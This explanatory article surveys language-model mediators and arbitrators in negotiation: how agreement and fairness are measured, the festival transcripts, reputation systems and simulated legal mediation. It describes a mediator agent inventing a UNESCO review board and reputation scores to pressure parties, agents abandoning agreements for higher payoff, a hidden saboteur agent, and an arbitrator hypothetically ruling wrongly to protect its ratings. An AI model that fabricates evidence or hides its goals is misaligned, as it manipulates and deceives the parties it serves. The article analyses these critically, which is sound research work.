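# Arbitrator and mediator agents in language-model negotiation

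## What a central agent can do in a negotiation, and how agreement and fairness are measured

A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a large language model and acts on the reply, for example by making an offer or booking a room. When agents work for different people or organisations, their instructions can clash, and they have to negotiate. Each agent or person with a position is a party to the negotiation. Some designers add a central agent, which receives every party's messages and reports back to the group. Depending on its instructions, it may only record what each party wants, or it may settle the matter itself. Whether it helps the parties agree, and whether they are treated fairly during the negotiation, depends a good deal on its powers and on how researchers measure agreement and fairness.

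### How the agents negotiate

The designer first writes a prompt for each party that specifies whom the model represents, what it must secure and where it can compromise. One model can play every party, so the parties may differ only in their prompts. The parties then negotiate in rounds. In each round, they read the current plan and any messages they receive, then write a reply, either in turn or all at once.

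The designer also decides who can read what. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) represents this as a function C(i, j, t), which equals 1 if agent i may send a message to agent j in round t and 0 otherwise. If every value is 1, every agent can broadcast to all the others. *Internet of Agents* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent networks, describes several other layouts, including the star, in which a central agent coordinates the rest. If the parties in a star have no other channel, each knows the other side's arguments only in the central agent's wording.

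The talks usually end after a fixed number of rounds, and sometimes earlier if the parties accept a plan or a score of agreement passes a threshold. "Deadlock" in such an experiment means no agreement within the limit, so a group that is deadlocked at round ten might have settled by round fifteen.

### From summarising to deciding

Suppose two agents share one meeting room. The sales agent has instructions to book it from 2:00 to 2:30 for a client call. The design agent has instructions to book the same half hour for a weekly review, because one team member leaves at 2:30.

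The least powerful central agent is a summariser, which only reports that both agents want the room at 2:00 and gives their reasons. A facilitator guides the discussion without proposing an outcome. It might ask the sales agent whether the call needs that room or just a quiet place, and ask the design agent whether the review could start earlier. A mediator proposes a compromise, such as holding the review at 1:30 and giving the design team first choice of the room next week, and either party may refuse it. An arbitrator makes a binding decision, such as giving the room to sales.

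Mediation can be divided further by style, and the mediator's prompt in *ProMediate* (2025), a framework for testing mediating agents, lists four. A "facilitative" mediator asks open questions and offers no solutions, which is facilitation in the sense above. An "evaluative" mediator gives opinions, points out weaknesses in a party's case and may suggest terms. A "transformative" mediator works on how the parties treat each other, and a "problem-solving" mediator generates options and encourages compromise. An evaluative mediator could tell the design agent that a weekly review is a weaker claim than a client call. That would put more pressure on the design agent than a list of options would, though the agent could still say no.

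A mediator can also contribute knowledge and resources that the parties lack. In *Dispute Resolution Using Argumentation-Based Mediation* (2014), which predates language-model agents, the mediator has its own resources and knowledge of past solutions, and combines these with what the parties supply to build proposals. In the meeting-room case, it might know of a second room. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes a mediator that queries the parties over repeated rounds while an algorithm searches for an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. The parties don't have to reveal all their preferences at the start.

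### Mediation and arbitration

Older multi-agent research distinguished arbitrators from mediators by whether the parties could refuse the third party's decision. In *Intelligent Techniques for Resolving Conflicts of Knowledge in Multi-Agent Decision Support Systems*, Khalil, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues (2014) say that both processes involve a third party, but the conflicting agents must accept its decision only in arbitration. They add that an arbitrator usually has more authority, more complete knowledge and a better ability to search for solutions than the disputing agents.

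Research on human disputes uses the same test. *Procedure*, a 1976 study by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, describes twelve ways of settling a conflict between two people. In its versions of mediation and arbitration, each side first presents its case and rebuts the other's. The mediator then discusses the evidence with the parties and suggests a resolution. If either party declines it, they must work out their own. The arbitrator instead closes the hearing and announces a decision. Halfway between the two is the "moot", in which the third party and both disputants must all agree, so a central agent in that role could block a deal but not impose one.

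Recent papers on language models use these words more loosely. Huang and colleagues call one of their risks "Non-convergence without an Arbitrator", but the agent that breaks the deadlock in their experiment only proposes compromises, which makes it a mediator. Wang and colleagues use "arbitration control" for a third party that resolves conflicts, possibly by deciding who speaks next, which gives it power over the conversation but not necessarily over the outcome. Legal usage is loose too. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of research on fair procedure, describes a New Jersey programme of "non-binding arbitration" whose awards the litigants could reject in favour of a trial. What happens when a party refuses a proposed outcome is therefore a safer guide to the third party's role than the label.

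### Three ways to measure agreement

Convergence is the movement of the parties towards one plan or answer. The most direct measure of it is whether the parties accept the plan. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. A language model then interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which participants adopted 87% of the time. This is some evidence of agreement, because the revision came after the pair had finished negotiating, and people who already had a deal could reject it without leaving with nothing.

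Acceptance is weaker evidence that a plan is good when the parties agree easily. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a comparison of people and language models in bargaining games. Both groups achieved similar total gains, but the models made conservative proposals that their counterparts usually accepted, while people conceded less and met more refusals. A high acceptance rate among language-model parties may therefore reflect how the models bargain more than how good the plan is. Parties can also accept a compromise in outline but disagree about the details, a problem called coordination friction. For example, the sales and design agents might both accept "share the half hour" and then argue over who goes first.

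An outside scorer, either a person or a separate model, can look for such loose ends by reading and rating the transcript without taking part in the talks. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues on dividing up work, OpenAI's GPT-5 read the whole dialogue and judged how much of the agents' work was redundant. The same method would work for agreement. However, the scorer sees only what the agents wrote, so a party that gave way because it was prompted to be polite can look just like one that got what it needed. Model scores also need to be checked against human ratings. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared ratings of model behaviour by humans and by language-model judges and found an average correlation of 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. At that level, model judges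 are useful but far from interchangeable with human raters, and the study did not rate negotiation.

The easiest way to measure agreement is to have the central agent score it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with three agents planning a festival, the central agent rated agreement from 0 to 10 after every round, and a run counted as a success once the score reached 8. Such scores are hard to interpret because the scorer is part of what the experiment is testing. If a designer rewrites a summariser's prompt to turn it into a mediator, the new prompt may change what the parties do, how generously the central agent scores them, or both, and the score alone cannot separate the two effects. A rule that checks only whether the score ever reached the threshold also counts a run as a success even if the parties later stopped agreeing. Asking the parties directly would help with both problems,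 as would giving the transcripts to a scorer that is not told which prompt the central agent had.

### Outcome, procedural and perceived fairness

A group can agree completely on an unfair plan. All three measures may show perfect agreement even if the design agent gives up the room every week. For similar reasons, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) recommends that researchers look beyond outcomes such as the share of talks that end in a deal. It recommends also examining how the agents behaved during the talks and whether an agent's strategy fits the intentions and norms of the people concerned.

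Outcome fairness is about how the parties divide gains and concessions, and economists have formal tests for it. An allocation is envy-free if no party would rather have another's share, and proportional if each of n parties gets at least 1/n of the total value as that party sees it. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), both people and language models called envy-free allocations fair significantly more often than proportional ones, and proportional ones fair more often than allocations that met weaker standards. One such standard tolerates envy if removing a single item from the other party's share would end it. Efficiency is a different property. Yang and Nyarko's model searched for revisions that leave at least one party better off and neither worse off, and a revision that gives the seller the entire extra gain would pass that test.

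Procedural fairness is about how the parties reach the outcome. Research on it goes back to the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who in the 1970s classified procedures by who controls them. Process control is influence over the evidence and arguments, and decision control is influence over the result. As MacCoun explains the classification, parties who bargain on their own keep both kinds of control, while in mediation they give up some process control but keep the decision. In an idealised adversarial trial they present their own evidence but a judge decides, and in an "autocratic" procedure the third party controls both the evidence and the decision. A central agent that chooses which arguments to pass on therefore takes some process control from the parties, even if it never decides anything.

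People seem to care about process control more consistently than about decision control. LaTour and colleagues asked 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg to compare twelve dispute-resolution procedures. Both groups preferred procedures with a full opportunity to present evidence. The Chapel Hill students wanted a third party to decide, but the Hamburg students did not, and they liked mediation and the moot best. Decades later, Welsh's *Disputants' Decision Control in Court-Connected Mediation* disputed Deborah Hensler's claim that litigants prefer to leave the decision to a third party. A designer should probably not assume that parties will find a mediator fairer than an arbitrator just because they can refuse the mediator's proposals.

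Thibaut and Walker also thought that the right procedure depends on the dispute. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that they separated conflicts over truth, where everyone gains from the correct answer, from conflicts of interest, where one side's gain is the other's loss. For the first they recommended a neutral decision-maker with control of the evidence, and for the second a process in which the parties present their own cases. The quarrel over the half hour is a conflict of interest. A disagreement about whether the room has a projector would be a conflict over truth, and the central agent could settle it by looking it up. In experiments, Sevier found that the public sees some court cases, such as a "whodunit" murder trial, as mainly about truth, although Thibaut and Walker had counted all legal cases as conflicts of interest.

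The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list of criteria in 1980, which Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, sets out. The meeting-room case shows what each would require of a central agent:

- Consistency: it applies the same rule to both teams, this week and next.
- Bias suppression: it does not favour sales because the sales department wrote its prompt.
- Accuracy: it works from the correct calendar.
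- Correctability: a party can get a mistaken booking reversed.
- Representation: both teams' reasons reach it and count.
- Ethicality: it does not lie to one agent about what the other said.

Tyler tested these ideas in interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. The chance to present one's case mattered, as did the authorities' honesty, their effort to be fair, their ethical conduct, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors and the absence of bias. Consistency, which earlier studies had found to matter most, was not among them, so the weight of each criterion probably varies with the setting. Leventhal's full set of criteria still seems useful, because a meta-analysis cited in *Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma* found that together they predict people's judgments of procedural fairness better than process control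 alone does.

Perceived fairness is how fair the parties themselves say the process or the outcome was, and it can differ from both of the others. *The Development of a Preference for Procedural Justice for Self and Others* describes Tyler's survey of defendants in Chicago's traffic court, where judges often dismissed cases without a hearing. Many of these defendants left unhappy because nobody had heard them, even though dismissal was the best outcome available. Conversely, MacCoun warns that people's desire for a voice and respectful treatment leaves them open to manipulation, since a courteous hearing can make a bad result feel acceptable. A language model that easily produces polite acknowledgements could plausibly have this effect, so a high fairness rating does not replace checking what each party gave up.

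### Why a model's satisfaction rating is weaker evidence

People's fairness ratings are imperfect reports of their experience, but researchers can at least show that the ratings are linked to what people go on to do. MacCoun reports a study of litigants in non-binding arbitration in US federal courts, in which the decision to accept an award was more strongly linked to how fair litigants thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20).

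Some simulations ask language models the same kind of question. The questionnaire in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of simulated price negotiations, asks whether the counterpart listened, whether the negotiator "lost face" and whether the process was fair. The model answers from the transcript and the role in its prompt. Its rating is not tied to any gain or loss for the model, and a prompt that describes an easy-going character may be enough to raise it.

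Other kinds of self-report by language models have been poor guides to their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models give stable descriptions of their own personality traits, but that these descriptions do not consistently predict what the models do in later tasks. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), higher self-ratings on several traits generally went with lower scores for the matching behaviour. Contreras wrote a questionnaire specifically for language models, in case tests designed for humans were the problem, and gave it to 25 models. Their answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour. On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated much more strongly with the ratings of language-model judges (0.53) than with those of people (0.18). A model judge's agreement that a model party is satisfied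 therefore adds little to the party's own report.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) raises the reasonable objection that earlier studies gave models the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions, so the gap may come from the method instead of the models. Asking parties to rate a negotiation's fairness right after it ends, in the same session, avoids part of this problem. All these studies also concern general traits and tendencies, so they apply to fairness ratings only by analogy. A test like the one on the litigants would settle the matter by checking whether parties that rate a process as unfair go on to refuse the deal or break it more often. Until someone runs that test, simulated ratings are most useful alongside human ones. *Personality engineering with AI agents* describes a research design of this kind, which combines human observations with model predictions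 and treats the predictions as possibly informative about people, but not as a replacement for them.

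## Reputation pressure, friction and unequal concessions in the festival transcripts

In the festival experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents that speak for different cultural communities have to agree on a shared plan. The groups usually stayed deadlocked when the central agent only summarised, and agreed once the same agent began to mediate. The researchers judged this by the central agent's own agreement scores, which do not measure what each party gave up. An appendix to their paper gives a better idea of that, with excerpts from both kinds of negotiation. Agent A speaks for an East Asian community and wants a large performance at midday, when Agent B, speaking for a South Asian religious community, wants absolute silence. Agent C speaks for a modern Western community and cares most about safety rules, consent and individual choice.

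### Ten rounds under the summariser

In round 3, A proposed performing from 12:00 to 12:30, followed by 10 minutes of silence for B. By round 5 it had cut the performance to 15 minutes, followed by 15 minutes of silence, and in rounds 7 to 9 it requested only 10 minutes and left B 20. B requested silence from 12:00 to 12:30 in round 3 and made the same request in rounds 8 and 9.

A had given up two-thirds of its performance time without getting closer to a deal, because the dispute was about the starting time and even a ten-minute show at noon would break a silence that begins at noon. A and C also made no progress on food. A wanted a formal round-table banquet in round 1 and still wanted one in round 8, while C wanted a buffet in both round 1 and round 9.

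The summariser's last report is less neutral than its role suggests. It scored agreement at 3 out of 10 and wrote that a plan was unlikely "without substantial concessions, especially from Agent A regarding performance timing". In effect, it said Agent A should give way, although Agent A had already cut its demand twice.

A also conceded in another run without a mediator, moving its performance from 12:00 to 11:00. That should have preserved B's silence, but Huang and colleagues report that such compromises soon broke down. So A didn't need a mediator to concede, but the mediator may have helped by writing the concession into a shared plan, which made it harder to lose in the next round.

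### How the mediator used reputation

In the mediated excerpts, the central agent suggests a timetable, but first it describes how each party would look to a neutral observer, such as a review board at UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency. In its telling, A has shown commitment to its culture but is "steadfastly inflexible" about its performance time. B deserves credit for upholding its spiritual traditions but seems "unyielding". C protects safety and rights but is "too rigid", even "overly bureaucratic".

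The mediator next summarizes these descriptions as arrows under the heading "Reputation Score Trend", pointing down for A and B and sideways for C. By round 6, when the parties have a plan, all three arrows point up. The mediator then warns of a "Lose-Lose" scenario in which the parties fail to act on their agreement, leading to press coverage of cultural discord, a backlash from participants and a worse reputation for all three communities.

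The mediator made all of this up. No review board read the messages, and the parties had no record from earlier festivals. The arrows don't follow an obvious rule. The mediator calls C too rigid but leaves its arrow level, and B's arrow goes from down to up although B never moved its silence. The arrows seem to track how close the group is to a deal more than how flexible each party has been.

The ratings also cover only the parties, so "reputation" here does not measure whether the mediator has earned anyone's trust. The device resembles evaluative mediation, but the criticism concerns a party's image instead of its case. This could put more pressure on some parties than on others. A's role puts collective honour first, so a warning that outsiders see too much "cultural pride" targets what A values most. B's role rests on sanctity, which public disapproval does not obviously threaten. By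 Leventhal's criteria, the device does badly on accuracy because the ratings have no factual basis, and the excerpts show no way for a party to correct a rating.

It isn't clear that the pressure worked. In the quoted part of the message in which A moves its performance, A says it wants to keep the prayer solemn while still showing off its community's spirit, and does not mention reputation. The "Lose-Lose" warning comes from round 6, three rounds after A moved. It is also unclear whose idea the device was. In their account of the setup, Huang and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for workable compromises and do not mention reputation, but the repeated heading looks like part of a template. A third version of the experiment, in which the mediator proposed the same compromises without the audience or the arrows, would show whether reputation made any difference.

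### Friction over half an hour

In round 3 of the mediated talks, A offered to move its performance to 1:00 PM. B insisted on silence from 12:00 to 12:30, suggested a short introduction to its own community's culture beforehand, and said it would "fully support" a performance by A at 12:30. Both parties had therefore accepted silence followed by the performance, but their proposed start times for the performance were half an hour apart.

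This is an odd case of coordination friction, because A offered to give up more than B had asked for. It probably happened because the parties write their messages at the same time, so neither could see the other's new offer, though the mediator could see both. The excerpts then skip to round 6, where the mediator reports "a strong consensus" for 1:00 PM and scores agreement at 9 out of 10. Nobody explains why 1:00 was chosen over 12:30. The organisers might need time to clear the space after prayers, or the parties may have kept the first workable plan.

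Language-model agents tend to get stuck in this way. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied pairs of agents that shared a pool of resources, such as wood and stone, with no central agent. Each agent needed a particular mix for its private projects. Each could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceeded the pool's supply, both got nothing for that round. The study ran 720 games of four rounds each, using only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it had all the information, so failures came mostly from the interaction rather than the difficulty of the sums.

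The pairs ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds, ranging from 6.9% when their goals were fully compatible to 24.7% when their goals conflicted most. In 41.7% of the failed rounds, a language-model judge found that an agent had abandoned an agreement made in the conversation. Some agents proposed a split, then ignored it and worked out an order from scratch. Others saw the partner accept their plan, then switched to an order that gave them a higher payoff. The judge agreed only moderately with human annotators, so the 41.7% is approximate.

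Yao and colleagues also found that after rounds that worked but paid less than they could have, pairs repeated exactly the same orders 29.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% after ordering too much. Agents fix obvious failures but often leave a mediocre success alone. A 1:00 PM performance is a mediocre success too, since it resolves the clash with the silence and so nothing forces anyone to go back to B's offer of 12:30.

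More information doesn't solve the problem by itself. For one pairing of models, the researchers showed each agent both projects before the talks. Rounds with excessive orders fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, but abandoned agreements barely changed (14.8% to 13.8%), and the rate at which pairs repeated a mediocre result doubled, from 23.1% to 46.7%. A central agent that only passes on accurate information may therefore leave this kind of friction in place. Reopening the plan would probably help more. For instance, the central agent could tell A that B is happy with 12:30 and ask whether A still prefers 1:00. It could also restate each party's commitment just before the party has to act on it. The festival experiment ended before the agents had to act on their plan, so the score of 9 reflects what they said they would do.

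### What each party gave up

A moved its performance by an hour, and B kept its full half hour of silence at the time it wanted. The 12:30 slot that B had offered went unused. C is harder to assess because the round 6 excerpt does not mention the food or the safety rules.

An uneven count does not prove that the outcome was unfair. B describes its silence as a religious duty tied to a particular time, whereas a performance can still take place at 1:00. It can be reasonable for the party with the more flexible demand to concede. A may also have gained something elsewhere, such as the round-table banquet. Formal tests of outcome fairness require the value each party places on each possible plan, and the festival setup gives the agents no numerical payoffs.

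The group left the 12:30 slot unused. A originally wanted noon, so it would presumably have preferred 12:30 to 1:00, and B had said that 12:30 was fine. Unless C objected or there was a practical obstacle, 12:30 would have been better for A and no worse for anyone else. Yang and Nyarko's model was built to search for this sort of improvement. In the festival, it would have helped A, which had already conceded the most.

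B also gained reputation while holding firm. It called its silence "inviolable" and gave up none of it, yet its reputation arrow went up. Someone writing a prompt for the next negotiation could easily conclude that their agent should call its main demand sacred. If a mediator treats every such claim as fixed, the burden of conceding will shift to whichever party is more candid about what it can give up.

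The prompts may have tilted the outcome, since A's role stresses harmony as well as honour, and A gave way in the excerpts from both conditions. The pattern might reflect how the model plays a harmony-loving character more than anything the mediator did, and it is very little evidence of how real East Asian or South Asian communities negotiate. Huang and colleagues could have learned more by swapping the demands, so that the harmony-minded agent needed the silence and the other one wanted to perform.

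Nobody asked A, B or C whether the result was fair. The closest measure is the mediator's own score, which rates agreement rather than fairness. The parties' answers would have been weak evidence, for the same reasons as any model's satisfaction rating, but they might have shown whether A had identified 12:30 as a time it could have had.

### Reputation based on conduct

The festival mediator's ratings came from an imagined audience. Other researchers calculate reputation from agents' past actions, and their results give some idea of when such ratings help a group agree.

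In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated over a project such as a drone-delivery scheme. Each deal settled five issues with four options apiece and needed the support of four of the five agents. Each agent had private scores for the options and a minimum total below which it was better off without a deal. One agent had the hidden goal of making the talks fail and disguised its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. The same agents met for 20 games of up to 15 rounds, with no central agent. Every game had at least one deal that all four honest agents could accept.

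After each game, every agent rated every other agent's trustworthiness from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. The researchers compared three ways of producing the rating:

- In the "beta" method, the model counts good and bad behaviour, such as keeping a compromise or dropping an endorsement without explanation, and a formula does the rest. With r good observations and s bad ones, trust is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), so an agent with no history gets 0.5. Older observations gradually lose weight.
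- In the rubric method, the model scores obstruction on five measures. They include how often an agent cast a deciding "no" and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. The new rating is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest game's result, so one bad game with a result of 0.2 lowers an initial 0.5 to 0.41.
- In the free-form method, the model picks its own criteria, and uses the same 70/30 update.

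The agents became good at spotting the saboteur. With two hard bargainers among the honest parties, they ranked the saboteur least trustworthy in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game, whichever method they used. Of the two main models, free-form ratings worked best for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and worst for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, while rubric ratings worked best for Grok and worst for Gemini. The beta method was reliable for both.

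Good ratings did not lead to more deals on their own. When agents received the scores without instructions on how to use them, agreement did not rise significantly under any method. Agreement rates for the free-form method and its controls, in per cent of games, were:

| Condition | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
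| No trust ratings | 41.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
| Real ratings, no instructions | 46.5 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Real ratings, with instructions | 53.5 | 68.5 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| All ratings fixed at 0.5, with instructions | 36.5 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 31.0 |
| Random ratings, with instructions | 46.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |

The largest gain, 23 points, came from Grok with real ratings and instructions. The instructions mattered even when the ratings stayed the same. In games with one hard bargainer, Sarker and colleagues replayed ratings that Grok had formed without instructions to agents that had instructions, and agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the rating method. Gemini often formed accurate ratings but then disregarded them. Two other models, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, already reached agreement in over 94% of games without any ratings, so the problem may be specific to certain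 models.

The rows with fixed and random ratings are the most relevant to the festival. These ratings carried no information, and they never produced a clear improvement over having no ratings, even when agents were told to use them. That counts somewhat against the idea that made-up ratings help groups agree. But the comparison is loose, because each agent privately received ratings of how far to trust the others, whereas the festival mediator told parties how they themselves looked. An invented rating could still put pressure on the party that receives it, even though it doesn't help anyone work out whom to trust.

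In most failed games, an honest party proposed a deal that every honest party could accept, but a single hard bargainer voted against it alongside the saboteur. With two hard bargainers and trust ratings, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's. The bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but noticed in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome. A central agent that could see how everyone meant to vote could point this out to the bargainer without inventing anything, though the study did not test one.

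When agents debate questions that have a correct answer, reputation instead helps decide whose answer should count. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that weighs agents' answers by reputation when three of ten agents may be malicious. In one example, the answer to a geometry problem is (3, −1). Seven honest agents get it right, but three malicious agents with excellent records all answer (3, 1), and they can win if the system weighs answers by past record alone. The system therefore also checks how far the other agents agree with each answer, has a small language model assess whether it is correct, and looks for signs of manipulation. It limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, then combines the answers of seven selected agents. It updates the agents' reputations only after settling on the final answer.

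On a set of 100 hard mathematics problems, MiniRep was right 66.75% of the time without an attack and 61.95% under attack. The best competing methods scored 59.25% and 54.37%. MiniRep beat every competitor in 84 of 112 attack conditions. Its results elsewhere were mixed, and on programming tasks it was slightly worse than the best competitor without an attack (77.75% against 79.50%) and about level under attack (78.15% against 77.92%). Zhang and colleagues skipped the debate and gave every method the same saved answers, so they tested how to combine answers without testing how agents persuade each other.

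MiniRep can use past performance because a mathematician who was right yesterday is more likely to be right today. In the festival dispute, however, there is no correct starting time for A's performance. A record of conduct could show that a party keeps its promises or blocks reasonable deals, as in the negotiation games, but not that its demand deserves less weight. A mediator that marks a party down for refusing to move is treating firmness in a conflict of interest as a mistake.

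### Trust in the arbitrator itself

The designers assigned the festival parties their mediator. If agents could choose who settles their disputes, the arbitrator would need a reputation of its own. A model of such a market by Wicks has AI agents pick arbitration services by quality, cost and reputation. When reputation can grow without limit, one service ends up with a lasting monopoly. When reputation is capped and each further success adds less to it, several services can compete and better ones still stand out. The model is deliberately minimal, so it mainly shows that how a marketplace adds up ratings can matter as much as the ratings themselves.

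Publishing an arbitrator's record can also distort the arbitrator's decisions. Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators’ Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, show that arbitrators whose past decisions are visible may deliberately rule wrongly when the correct ruling would make them look biased. For example, an arbitrator who has correctly sided with employers in five straight cases has a reason to side with the employee in the sixth, whatever the evidence. A language-model arbitrator instructed to protect its ratings could plausibly do the same, and parties who saw only a balanced record could not tell that it had.

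Reputation also deters arbitrators less if they can abandon a bad one. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on markets for AI agents, notes that any agent with a good reputation can protect it for future business or exploit it by cheating now. It adds that when new identities are easy to create, one owner may run several agents at once, and many of the usual checks on cheating weaken. Two parties who each reject the other's preferred arbitrator and settle on a third could then find that the same company runs all three.

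## AgentMediation: simulated legal disputes with a mediator

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulate the mediation of real civil disputes from a Chinese court database. In their system, AgentMediation, a language model plays each party and a mediator, who ends the session by writing a final proposal. They ran more than 14,000 sessions based on 330 disputes, varying how combative the parties were, what had caused the dispute and whether the mediator could look up the law. Every session had a mediator, so the results reveal much more about the parties than about the mediator.

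### From court record to simulated session

The Supreme People's Court of China released the database. Each entry gives the background of a dispute, describes how the mediators resolved it and lists the relevant laws, but leaves out the conversation to protect privacy. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the parties, facts and points of contention from each entry, and checked the results by hand.

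In one entry, Sun agreed in 2009 to transfer the right to use a government-managed flat to Gong for 6,700 yuan per square metre. Gong paid and took possession, but the formal transfer stalled, and in 2023 the local government ended such transfers. Sun sued to get the flat back. The real mediators inspected the flat, studied the prices of similar private homes and proposed a refund based on 20,000 yuan per square metre, which both sides accepted. The fact list for the simulated mediator leaves out that price but mentions research to estimate "a reasonable refund amount", which reveals how the case ended. The list also spares the simulated mediator a good deal of fact-finding.

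A session has five stages, which the researchers adapted from a Harvard handbook on dispute resolution:

1. The system presents the background of the dispute.
2. The mediator and the parties introduce themselves, and the parties state their claims.
3. The mediator receives the facts and writes a first proposal, including the points in dispute, the relevant laws and a solution.
4. The parties bargain over the proposal, by default for up to five rounds, while the mediator suggests changes.
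5. The mediator writes a final proposal, whether or not the parties have agreed.

Each party then accepts the final proposal, rejects it, or expresses uncertainty. Any party can refuse, so the central agent is a mediator in the strict sense.

In some sessions, one or all of the parties also have a conflict style. The five styles come from the Thomas-Kilmann instrument, a test of how people handle conflict that rates assertiveness (pursuing your own concerns) and cooperativeness (attending to other people's). A competing party is high in assertiveness and low in cooperativeness, and an accommodating party is the reverse. Collaborating parties are high in both, avoiding parties are low in both, and compromising parties are moderate in both.

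### Who produces the ratings

The success rate is the share of sessions in which every party accepts the final proposal, so a single "uncertain" makes a session a failure. The models playing the parties also rate their satisfaction on five levels from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 100, with "medium" at 50. The prompt describes the highest level as a proposal that fits the party's main concerns and a process that made it feel respected. This combines outcome and procedural fairness, so a low score doesn't show which was missing. Simulated satisfaction is also weak evidence because the model has nothing at stake.

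A language-model judge scores the other two measures based on the whole session. Consensus is how far the parties have converged on the main issues, and litigation risk is how likely the dispute is to end up in court. Chen and colleagues call both measures "objective" because a third party rates them, but the ratings still depend on one model's assessment of text generated by other models.

To check the ratings, the researchers asked legal experts to score 50 sessions on each scale, with three experts per scale. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model judge, DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.67 with the experts' majority view on litigation risk, 0.52 on consensus and 0.36 on satisfaction. The experts agreed with one another about as well (0.61, 0.53 and 0.34), so the judge was roughly as reliable as another expert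 would have been. Agreement on how satisfied the simulated parties were was low even among the experts.

### How the parties' conflict styles change the result

DeepSeek-V3 also played the parties and the mediator in the main experiment. The first column below gives the success rate when one randomly chosen party had the style, and the other columns give the results when all parties did.

| Conflict style | Success, one party (%) | Success, all parties (%) | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
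|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82 | 82 | 54.77 | 70.96 | 24.00 |
| Compromising | 95 | 99 | 58.67 | 75.25 | 19.25 |
| Collaborating | 93 | 99 | 61.10 | 76.25 | 19.00 |
| Accommodating | 88 | 97 | 53.35 | 75.50 | 16.75 |
| Avoiding | 54 | 37 | 44.73 | 60.75 | 25.50 |
| Competing | 29 | 11 | 35.00 | 33.00 | 64.00 |

With the same kind of mediator, a single competing party cut the success rate from 82% to 29%. The cause of the dispute mattered too. Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite the cases to stress a particular cause, and success rates ranged from 68% for outside events, such as a natural disaster, to 36% for misconduct by a party. In a smaller test on 100 cases, parties in a conflict over resources settled 1% of the time when they competed and 90% of the time when they collaborated. A mediator's success rate could therefore depend heavily on the parties it is tested with.

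Some parties did better when they could change style. In another 100-case test, each party reviewed the talks after every turn and decided whether to keep its style. The success rate rose from 36% to 85% for avoiding parties, but only from 8% to 9% for competing parties.

Chen and colleagues describe the difference between the first two columns as group polarisation, meaning that a style has a stronger effect when every party has it. For example, success among competing parties fell from 29% to 11%, and litigation risk rose from 40.50 to 64.00. A simpler explanation is that two stubborn parties are harder to reconcile than one. In social psychology, group polarisation usually means that discussion leaves a group's members with more extreme views than they started with. To show this, the researchers would have to measure each party's position before and after the talks.

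The paper's other main idea, surface-level consensus, is more useful for judging a mediator. The term describes parties who agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. The paper's example is the accommodating parties, who reached nearly the same consensus score as the collaborating ones (75.50 against 76.25) but were less satisfied (53.35 against 61.10). On the 100 cases used to test changes of style, 95% of the accommodating groups accepted the final proposal, but the gap in satisfaction was much wider (47.20 against 68.89), which the acceptance rate alone would not have shown.

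The model judge also seems to have missed it. It was instructed to rate litigation risk as "medium", or 50, if the parties were so accommodating that they suppressed their core demands, yet accommodating groups had the lowest average risk, 16.75. Either few of them were suppressing their demands, or the judge scored politeness as satisfaction. Satisfaction also fell when every party was accommodating, which is a little odd because what one party gives up usually goes to another. The models may have been playing self-denying characters.

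### A second model and more time to bargain

The researchers repeated the experiment with GLM-4-Plus, a closed model, and found broadly the same pattern. With no assigned style, 71% of sessions succeeded. When all parties shared a style, the success rate was 87% for compromising, 82% for collaborating, 75% for accommodating, 45% for avoiding and 18% for competing.

Chen and colleagues say that surface-level consensus appeared again, but the effect was weak. Accommodating parties scored 68.01 on satisfaction, only about three points below collaborating parties (71.18) and slightly above parties with no assigned style (66.87). Group polarisation was also less regular, because a fully accommodating group succeeded less often than a group with one accommodating party (75% against 79%). The evidence that competing parties rarely settle is therefore much stronger than the evidence that accommodating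 parties are secretly unhappy.

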